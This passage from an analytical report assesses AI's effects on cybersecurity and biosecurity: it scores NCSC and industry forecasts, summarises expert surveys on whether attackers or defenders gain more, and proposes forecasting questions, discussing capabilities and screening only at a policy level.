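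Laboratory work suggests the original gap was less dangerous than it looked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins and concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably redesign a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped the screening software.

In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated tools on a harder version of the task. Two did well without further changes. The third missed many dangerous sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though other versions of both did better. The test used only variants that at least three of the four tools had caught in the original study, so it is weak evidence about how the tools handle the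 variants that had escaped. Several of the researchers work for companies that develop screening software or sell DNA.

In this case defenders fixed most of the weakness before the study made it public. But the study measures how well defenders kept up with AI, not how much AI helped them. Their lead may not last, since the researchers expect the current method to become less effective as design tools improve. Software that instead predicts what a sequence does, the approach Amanfu tested, was not ready for use by July 2026.

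The effect on actual attacks is unknown. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Some suppliers don't screen orders at all, so updating the screening software has no effect on their orders.

### Why credit is hard to assign

New epidemics are rare, so even a perfect record is weak evidence that a system detects them reliably. A system that catches all of the first three outbreaks it faces could still have a true sensitivity of only 29%. Common diseases provide more data, but a system that detects seasonal flu well may not do as well with a new disease.

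Hindsight makes the records of warning systems look better than they were. After an epidemic, people look for the first warning and can nearly always find an article or alert that seems to fit. To judge that alert fairly, we would also need every other alert the system sent that year. Agencies could avoid this problem by running a new system silently alongside the old one and recording all its alarms before anyone knows which are real.

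Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on whether the system is supposed to find any unusual illness or only the start of an epidemic. Most of the Korean agency's 425 events were real disease, with dengue fever the most common, and Shanghai's 1,700 flagged patients did have pneumonia. Developers who choose the definition after seeing the results can make the same system look precise or useless.

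An early alarm helps only if someone acts on it. The German team reported 223 threats and updates between February and August 2023, and 27 of them (12%) reached the weekly call between national and state health authorities. Only two of the team's six officers agreed that the threats they find in EIOS lead to public health action. If AI raised every alarm five days earlier, but officials responded early to only one in five and waited for laboratory confirmation of the rest, the response would start one day earlier on average.

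## How official and industry forecasts have fared

A forecast that AI will bring more cyberattacks is an early warning, and it can come in time, come too late or be a false alarm. It can also be too safe to be useful, because an agency that predicts more attacks every year will be right in most years, whether or not AI contributes to them.

### What makes a forecast possible to score

A forecast needs four things before anyone can score it:

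- A date after which we can say that the event did not happen. A forecast for "soon" never expires.
- An outcome that outsiders can observe. With the right figures, anyone can check whether attacks on hospitals doubled, but not whether the threat "evolved".
- A probability, which separates a confident mistake from a cautious one.
- A comparison, usually with a simple guess such as "last year's trend continues". A forecaster who does no better than this has shown no skill.

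A common way to score a forecast is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 85% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Intelligence agencies usually write "likely" or "unlikely" instead of giving a percentage. In the UK, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains a yardstick that gives each term a probability range, and the NCSC uses it for all its judgements.

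| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

An analyst who calls ten things "highly likely" should expect one or two not to happen. One failure is therefore weak evidence of the analyst's skill, and a long record without failures suggests the analyst was underconfident. The yardstick provides the probability, but the NCSC's forecasts are often vague about the date and the outcome.

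### January 2024: forecasts to 2025

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* is the oldest of three assessments and the only one whose forecast period has clearly ended. The verdicts below are based on public evidence up to December 2026.

| Judgement | Stated likelihood | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Untestable | Serious incidents rose, but nobody has isolated AI's share |
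| The threat comes from better versions of existing techniques | None given | Borne out | No public sign of a new kind of attack in the period |
| AI makes it easier to research targets and deceive people | Almost certain | Borne out | AI-driven attacks on people were widespread by 2025 |
| Only well-resourced attackers make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Borne out | Most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research in 2025 |
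| Faster analysis of stolen data makes attacks more damaging | Almost certain | Untestable | Victims rarely learn how thieves analysed their data |
| Easier access for novices adds to ransomware | Likely | Untestable | No count separates these cases from other ransomware |
| Criminal markets spread AI-enabled tools | Almost certain | Borne out | True by late 2026, though the forecast had no end date |
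| AI makes it harder to patch known flaws in time | Highly likely | Untestable | Attackers got quicker, but the cause is unclear |

None of the NCSC's eight forecasts failed, but four can't be tested, and some of the others were easy to get right. Attackers were already using AI for phishing when the NCSC made its forecasts, so predicting that existing trends would continue would have been about as accurate. A later NCSC review, summarised by Alston Privacy, reported that attackers had used AI to run fully automated phishing campaigns against specific people and to automate stages of an attack.

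The first judgement shows how hard it is to attribute a trend to AI. The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) notes a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents over a year. IBTimes UK's *What Does NCSC Say About China's Role* puts the number of these incidents at 18, which implies 12 the year before. A rise from 12 to 18 could easily be chance, and even a real rise could have come from more criminals or worse defences.

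The NCSC also estimated uplift separately for three groups of attackers, which few forecasters do. It expected novices to gain most in deceiving people and nothing in moving through a network after a break-in. GPT-4o's poor results in AISI's simulated company network fit the second expectation, but Mythos Preview succeeded there only a few months after the forecast period ended.

The NCSC had allowed for such a jump. It assumed in its forecasts that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, and warned that one could matter a lot for malware and zero-days.

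### May 2025: forecasts to 2027

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the emphasis from deceiving people to finding and exploiting flaws.

| Judgement | Stated likelihood | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Too early | AI-assisted attacks are rising, but the trend in all attacks is unclear |
| The most significant development is AI that helps find and exploit flaws | Highly likely | Borne out | Models improved enormously at both in 2026 |
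| AI brings more attacks on systems without the latest patches | Almost certain | Borne out | The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses |
| AI further shortens the time from disclosure to exploitation | Almost certain | Untestable | The time fell, but AI's share is unknown |
| More states and criminals get AI-enabled tools | Highly likely | Borne out | Open models and ready-made attack software are cheap |
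| Skilled attackers get better at finding and using zero-days | Highly likely | Too early | Models can do it, but there is little evidence of attackers doing so |
| Skilled attackers use AI to avoid detection and attack at scale | Highly likely | Too early | There is good evidence for scale, but little for evasion |
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and those that don't | Almost certain | Untestable | Nobody defined where the line runs |
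| Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Untestable | Nobody defined "more vulnerable" or how large a lag counts |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance | Too early | It has not happened so far |
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | Not borne out in tests, too early for real attacks | See below |

Three further judgements are very unlikely to prove wrong. In one, the NCSC was almost certain that insufficient security would give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. "Almost certain" appears in five of the six key judgements, so the NCSC took few risks with them.

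The NCSC's forecast about automation was much bolder. It thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's Zero Energy range with no human help. The forecast was about the "development" of such attacks, which, read literally, includes success in a test range. On a stricter reading, an attack would have to succeed against a real organisation with people defending it, and nobody was defending Zero Energy.

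AI agents have also broken into a real company, Hugging Face, but the NCSC didn't define an "advanced" attack, so it's unclear whether this was one. The forecast's end date is also ambiguous, because "to 2027" could mean the start of that year, which is weeks away, or the end of it.

Even on the literal reading, this was a moderate error. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, so about three in ten events described that way should happen. A forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% but much better than the 0.90 for calling it a remote chance (5%). The NCSC had also warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

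### November 2026: forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the series to 2028. The agency's annual review, published in the same month, makes several forecasts for the same period. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two that the NCSC considers highly likely:

- Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028.
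- China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028.

The ransomware forecast is the easier one to score, but its deadline and wording are still ambiguous. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) takes "by 2028" to mean the next two years, but on a strict reading the forecast ends at the start of 2028, after 14 months. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that consults a model while it runs or malware that a model helped to write, and investigators would have to find out which it was. The UK and the EU have blamed Russia's security service for an attack in December 2025 on Poland's energy grid, which could have cut off 500,000 people. A similar attack in Britain would count only if somebody showed that AI had powered the malware.

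The forecast would also be reasonable even if ransomware attacks with AI-powered malware were rare. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem between January and May 2026, or about 40 a month. At that rate, there will be roughly 560 more by the start of 2028. If only one in 300 were such an attack, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, the middle of the "highly likely" range.

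The forecast about China and Russia is harder to test, since outsiders can't see what intelligence services do routinely. It may also add little, because the NCSC already thought in January 2024 that all types of attacker were using AI to some degree.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a June 2026 forecast by the NCSC that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The NCSC's "highly likely" forecast in November was about a single ransomware attack, which is a much lower bar than exploitation at scale, so the stronger wording doesn't show that the agency became more worried.

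| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI matters most for attackers | Deceiving people and researching targets | Finding and exploiting flaws | Doing familiar things faster and at greater scale |
| Who gains | Skilled groups, and novices in simple attacks | A wider range of states and criminals | States and criminals, with China best placed |
| What AI does for defence | Offsets some of the threat, by an unknown amount | Helps those who keep pace and leaves many behind | Defenders keep a "structural advantage" if they invest |

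All three times, the NCSC expected attackers to improve old techniques more than invent new ones. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports the latest version, that AI is more likely to enhance existing tactics than to find brand-new vulnerabilities. AI found thousands of new vulnerabilities that year, and only a week earlier governments and companies had rushed out updates after it helped find two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of websites. But the NCSC is forecasting what attackers will do, and they can keep using old flaws as long as those still work.

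The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, adds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals. If so, past targets remain a reasonable guide to future ones, though the list will probably grow as attacks get cheaper.

### Other official forecasts

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint alert that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The alliance had good reason to stop forecasting in years, since progress had just run more than a year ahead of AISI's trend. But "transform" doesn't specify an observable outcome, and "months" could mean 3 or 23.

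The alliance could easily have improved the alert by saying, for example, that it was 80% confident that at least one member would report a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks by the end of 2026. The NCSC reported such a rise in November, so that forecast would have come true.

A November warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had the same problem. He said there was a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months", but "real prospect" is not on the yardstick, so we don't know whether he meant 20% or 80%.

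The US National Academies predicted that AI would, for a while, speed up attack more easily than defence. Events since then fit that prediction well, particularly the long backlogs of unpatched flaws, but the Academies did not say when this period would end.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 concluded that AI's overall effect on cyberattacks was unclear. This was about the present, so it can hardly be scored as a forecast. It was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but anyone who took it as a forecast of little change would have been misled within months.

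### Industry predictions

Companies' predictions need extra scrutiny because many of these companies sell AI models or security products, and warning that a model will soon be dangerous also advertises its capabilities.

| Prediction | What is missing | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025: its models will soon reach its lower biology threshold | An exact date, a probability and an independent judge | Borne out, by OpenAI's own decision |
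| Microsoft, May 2026: its patch counts will keep growing for some time | An end date, an amount and a probability | Consistent with events so far |
| OpenAI, October 2026: defenders have a brief window in which AI favours them | An end date, a measure and a probability | Untestable |

OpenAI both made its prediction about biology and decided when it had come true, and it treats the threshold as reached only as a precaution. The prediction was still useful because it gave others notice that stricter safeguards were coming.

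Microsoft gains little from advertising its own flaws, which makes its prediction more credible. It also knows how many repairs it has under way, so it was partly describing its own plans. Of the three forecasts, OpenAI's "defender's window" best suits its maker's interests, since OpenAI offers the tools defenders would need to act during it.

A company's forecasts, and its judgements about the past, deserve more weight when they go against its interest. Mandiant earns money from responding to break-ins and would benefit from alarm about AI, yet it played down AI's role in the breaches of 2025.

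### Record patches without a matching wave of attacks

The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 imply that both attacks and the discovery of flaws should have risen sharply by now. Discovery has risen sharply; Horne said in November that big technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched over a thousand in a month. But according to Martin, experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation as of 3 November.

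Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays the same. If attackers make 1,000 attempts every month and the share that uses AI goes from 5% to 20%, AI-assisted attacks rise from 50 to 200. The NCSC may also have needed until late November to recognise a pattern that began in September.

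The NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents appears to have fallen by 61%, but this is poor evidence that attacks declined. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* gives 204 nationally significant incidents for the previous review. But the same article quotes Horne in April 2026 as calling the number of incidents "fairly steady". At the earlier rate of 17 a month, there would have been about 119 in the seven months to the end of March alone, well over the 80 reported for the full year. The NCSC may have changed how it classes incidents.

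There are at least four ways to explain why patches surged before attacks did.

Defenders may have moved first. They had early access to the strongest models, and attackers can no longer use the flaws that defenders patched in time. This explanation fits the record patch counts, but it works only where people installed the patches. According to Martin, the NCSC finds that even state-linked hackers often use flaws that already have a patch.

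Attackers may simply have been slow to adopt AI. The rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, about when AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag suggested that a freely available model would match Mythos Preview. Attackers may have been waiting for such a model, but the arrival of convenient software may have mattered more. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors have suffered incidents involving attack software originally built for authorised security tests, and the NCSC says these tools give the typical attacker no new capability.

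Many attacks may go unseen, especially those by spies, who try not to be noticed. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise in the year to August, over four times the number of attacks reported to the agency. Some alerts will have been false, and one report can cover several victims, but many attacks clearly go unreported. Unseen attacks can explain why no rise has been recorded only if their share has grown, and nobody has shown that it has.

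Alternatively, the forecasts of a surge may be wrong about what limits attackers. If criminals already have more unpatched systems to attack than they have time for, finding new flaws faster won't produce more attacks. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. If time is the limit, attacks will rise when AI saves criminals labour, and the number of newly found flaws will matter much less.

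The evidence from November best fits the explanations that attackers were late to act and that labour became cheaper, and both could be true. Early action by defenders probably prevented some attacks too, but it can't explain why attacks on old, unpatched weaknesses didn't rise until autumn. If new flaws start to matter, the share of attacks that use zero-days or very recent patches should grow during 2027. If cheaper labour is the main factor, total attacks should grow while that share stays flat or falls.

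### The NCSC's two views of who benefits

The NCSC seems inconsistent about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Chismon argued in September that AI currently helps attackers more. Two months later, the annual review stated that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can decide what behaviour is acceptable on them.

The two views are consistent if the first describes the present and the second describes what defenders could achieve. The agency adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption. But together the views can't be tested as a forecast, because if attackers do well in 2028, the result can be put down to defenders not investing enough, and any success by defenders would seem to confirm the structural advantage. A testable version would specify how much investment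 is enough and set dated targets for improvement, such as the share of critical systems patched within two weeks.

Martin reports that the government is investing £70 million in a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million in the first phase of Cyber Shield, the NCSC's network of defensive AI agents. Another project, DROMOS, started as a four-week pilot and went on to find hundreds of potential security issues in live government systems. The combined £130 million is less than 1% of the £14.7 billion that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations each year, according to government research that Constantin cites. It is also less than the roughly £196 million that Jaguar Land Rover lost directly in a single attack.

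Most of the investment will have to come from companies. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but lacks the commercial incentives to do so. The government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. If that becomes law, it could do more than either programme to realise the defenders' advantage.

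After AISI's Zero Energy result in December, Peter Haigh wrote for the NCSC that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency's November advice had focused on basics, such as keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access and backing up important data. These measures address the attacks the NCSC sees now, which exploit old weaknesses. They may not stop a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, and organisations may have only a few months to go beyond them before anyone can download a comparable model.

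## What expert surveys and probability forecasts say

An agency such as the NCSC publishes one agreed judgement. Surveys and forecasting panels collect separate answers from many people, usually as numbers, so they also show how much people disagree. Most of their questions about AI and security concern attacks or harm, and few concern defence.

### Which side cybersecurity experts expect to gain

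Guo and colleagues combined a count of benchmarks, a literature review and an expert survey in the October 2025 version of their study. They collected 34 benchmarks by starting with well-known ones and following citations. For the review, they searched for work from 2021 to August 2025 and narrowed over 500 papers and reports to 183. The table shows their findings for each step of defence.

| Defensive step | Benchmarks | AI use in the literature |
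|---|---|---|
| Testing systems before an attack | 13 | Some real use, no sign of wide adoption |
| Detecting attacks | 4 | Real use against malware and intrusions |
| Reproducing flaws and finding their causes | 2 | Mostly research |
| Writing fixes | 5 | Research, with limited real use |
| Installing fixes | 0 | None |

Guo and colleagues list 24 benchmarks for defence and 16 for attack, counting some more than once. Xu and colleagues' list of benchmarks for AI agents leans towards attack. The lists differ largely because half of Guo and colleagues' defensive entries test only whether a model can detect flaws, often within a single function. Scores also vary a lot between tests of the same skill. The best agents succeeded at over 90% of the patching tasks in BountyBench but under 30% of those in SecCodePLT.

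A literature review covers only published work. Incident reports usually describe the damage rather than the attacker's steps, so the review probably missed some use of AI in attacks. It could also have missed companies that use AI to install patches, since they have little reason to write papers about it.

The researchers emailed the survey to colleagues in AI and security and asked them to pass it on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and no question got more than 46 answers. About half of those who stated their experience had worked in cybersecurity for three years or less.

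Respondents rated AI's current help with attacks on computer systems at 3.2 out of 5 and its help with defending them at 2.7. They also scored the future balance on a scale from 0 (only attackers benefit from AI) to 100 (only defenders benefit). The intervals below are based on the number of respondents (35) and the spread of their answers.

| Period | Average score | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the average |
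|---|---|---|---|
| Next 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 | 26–43 |
| Next 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 | 36–51 |
| Next 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 | 41–59 |

Respondents clearly expected attackers to gain more over two years, though about 29% expected defenders to. The ten-year average was almost exactly at parity, but individual answers varied widely. Their standard deviation was 26, not much lower than the 29 or so expected if everyone had picked a number at random from the whole scale.

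Guo and colleagues also express the two-year result as a 31.7% advantage for attackers. This figure is the distance from parity as a share of the maximum possible distance, not the probability that attackers will win.

Those who expected attackers to gain mostly cited the asymmetries described earlier, such as an attacker needing only one success. They also pointed out that attackers profit directly from break-ins, while defensive spending rarely brings an immediate return. Those who expected the gap to close thought that defenders would have more data, more money and earlier access to new models. One respondent argued that most attacks exploit the lack of basic measures, such as phishing filters and rapid patching, and that AI could make these widely available.

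### Expected dates for attack and defence

Respondents to the same survey estimated when AI would be able to perform eight attack activities and nine defensive ones without human help. On the scale they used, 1 means "already", 2 means "in the next two years" and 3 means "in 3–5 years". The average was 2.3 for attack and 2.8 for defence, so they expected autonomous attacks sooner.

However, the defensive tasks were worded more strictly. One attack task was to "identify and locate" flaws in a vulnerable machine, such as a web server. The matching defensive tasks were to detect most flaws with few false alarms and few misses, and to find the root causes of all vulnerabilities. Respondents expected finding root causes to take longest, with an average of 3.4. Phishing is a fairer comparison, because the attacker has to trick users into clicking and the defender has to block the messages reliably.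 The phishing averages were 1.4 for attack and 1.7 for defense, a smaller gap than the overall one.

Offensive and defensive capabilities both seem to have advanced faster than these averages suggest. The survey described a network with a web server, a database, internal users and a server that controls access. Just over a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network, which nobody was defending, and the best models repaired most of the flaws in CWE-bench.

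### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various capabilities. The table gives the experts' median answers.

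| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

If the risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would add up to about 3% over ten years, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

The safeguards remove nearly 90% of the added risk, but they require developers to keep the parameters of leading models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions. They also require major economies to make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders. Current practice falls well short, since companies publish strong open-weight models and some suppliers don't screen orders at all.

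Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025. The forecast was wrong by more than five years, and the condition attached to the 1.5% estimate had been met before the study appeared.

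Forecasters apparently did not raise their estimates to about 1.5% after that, though one might have expected them to. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that a later panel of 77 people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for 2028, even though their question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But people may overestimate how much a test result would worry them, or decide that the test matters less once a model has passed it.

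There was some reason to be less worried. Parry and colleagues had asked the panel to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while the generalist forecasters expected 16%.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial using 2026 models, and 11% using 2030 models.

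### Questions about attacks and losses

Later panels have asked more questions about cybersecurity, mostly about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, generalist forecasters and the public from May and June 2026. One question was about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

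Even the higher figure is below the recent trend. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts may have expected better defences or a natural slowdown, or they may not have compared their answers with the trend. Losses depend on both attackers and defenders, so the forecast doesn't separate better attacks from worse defences. Many respondents also expected deception to drive the losses, and patching software does little to stop deception.

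The same survey asked about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure would count, as would attacks. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) has much more precise terms. Forecasters estimated the probability that such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The question listed 19 countries, specified who could attribute an attack to a state, and gave examples of disruption, such as a two-hour outage. The final forecast from 67 people was 4%, and the event did not happen.

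An attack on Poland's energy grid could not have counted, however much AI it used, because Poland is not one of the 19 countries. The criteria were looser about the role of AI, since a credible news report that called an attack "AI-assisted" would have been enough to establish it.

Two other forecasts attach dates to capability thresholds for misuse, but neither does so for defence. In Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, eight people forecast whether OpenAI would rate a model's cyber risk as at least "Medium" by the end of 2025, and it did. In the timeline *AI and biological risk*, one forecaster expected AI to be able to help novices acquire biological weapons by late 2025.

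### Most forecasters expected too little progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Generalist forecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had forecast only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

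Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but the forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. On the curve that scores usually follow, going from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain from a low score can be an early sign of a large one.

Forecasters also underestimated AI's cyberattack skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for that year were fairly close, but forecasters expected a best score of 62% on Cybench and models reached 82%.

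The errors look different when sorted by capability, uplift and effect.

| What people forecast | Kind | Typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a written test | Capability | After 2030 | April 2025 |
| Best Cybench score in 2025 | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Three-hour software tasks at 80% success | Capability | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Novices with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | Uplift | 27% | 5.2% |
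| AI-enabled state attack disrupts G20 infrastructure by July 2026 | Effect | 4% | Did not happen |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Effect | Not expected | None so far |

Forecasters underestimated what models could do in tests, overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory, and were about right on two effects. Six forecasts are too few to generalize from, and one of them concerns a single trial with 2025 models. But these results are no reason to assume that forecasts of uplift and harm are too low just because forecasts of test scores were.

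### Why faster progress doesn't settle the order

Suppose attackers are expected to cross their threshold in two years and defenders in three. If AI improves twice as fast as expected and both times halve, attackers will cross in one year and defenders in 18 months. Attackers will still cross first, but the gap will shrink from a year to six months.

Faster AI progress can change which side crosses its threshold first if one side also depends on slow human work. Suppose a model that can repair the relevant flaws is due in 12 months, installing the repairs takes another 9, and a model that can exploit the flaws is due in 24. Defence then crosses first, after 21 months. If AI progresses twice as fast but installation still takes 9 months, offence crosses first, after 12 months, and defence crosses after 15.

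Faster AI progress hurts whichever side has the longer human delays, and that side may be the attackers. Criminals may take months to adopt a new model, while a company that repairs its own online service can protect every user at once. In biology, both sides face delays, because novices still have to learn laboratory work and health agencies still have to confirm cases. We therefore have to measure these delays separately. A forecaster who learns from Todd's review should move both dates earlier before deciding whether to change their order.

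### Three questions that could settle it

The three questions below are about which side will cross a stated threshold first, which none of the forecasts above covers. For each question, forecasters would give a probability to each of four possible answers: offence first, defence first, both together, or neither by the deadline.

| | Software flaws | Attacks in the field | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
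| Offensive task | Exploit newly reported flaws | Exploit flaws within 30 days of their disclosure | Complete the three core tasks of the Active Site trial |
| Defensive task | Repair the same flaws, blocking hidden exploits and keeping the program working | Fix flaws within four weeks of their listing by CISA | Raise correct alarms a week earlier than the existing system, with no more false alarms |
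| Actor | Anyone with an open-weight model and $10 per attempt | All attackers; the organisations in Verizon's report | Novices with AI; a national health agency with AI |
| Level required | 80% on one attempt, for either task | Offence: twice as many flaws as in 2025. Defence: 90% of affected instances | Offence: 25% of novices, and significantly more than without AI. Defence: half of outbreaks |
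| Source | First study of at least 200 flaws in which a model reaches 80% on either task | CISA's catalogue; Verizon's annual report | A randomised trial; a live test of both warning systems side by side |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | Data for 2028 | End of 2030 |

The first question requires a single study to test both tasks. With separate studies, offence might seem to cross the threshold first only because someone measured it earlier. For both tasks, agents would get the source code but no description of the flaw, since a description would make patching easier.

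For attacks in the field, the question is about the number of flaws exploited rather than the share, because the share can fall when firms disclose more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared US technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. For example, if attackers exploit 6 flaws out of 100 one year and 6 out of 300 the next, the share falls by two thirds.

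The defensive level in that question is ambitious, because 35% of affected instances were still open after four weeks in the data for Verizon's latest report. If organisations cut that share to 20%, the answer could still be "neither". Asking the question at several levels, such as 75%, 80% and 90% fixed, would show how much the order depends on the threshold.

The biology question is the hardest to settle, because it needs two expensive studies that may never take place. "Neither by the deadline" could mean either that both sides fell short or that nobody measured them, so forecasters should also estimate the chance that each study happens. The panel's median forecast of 11% for novices in 2030 suggests that most members would not expect offence to reach 25% by then, but nobody has asked them about the health agency.
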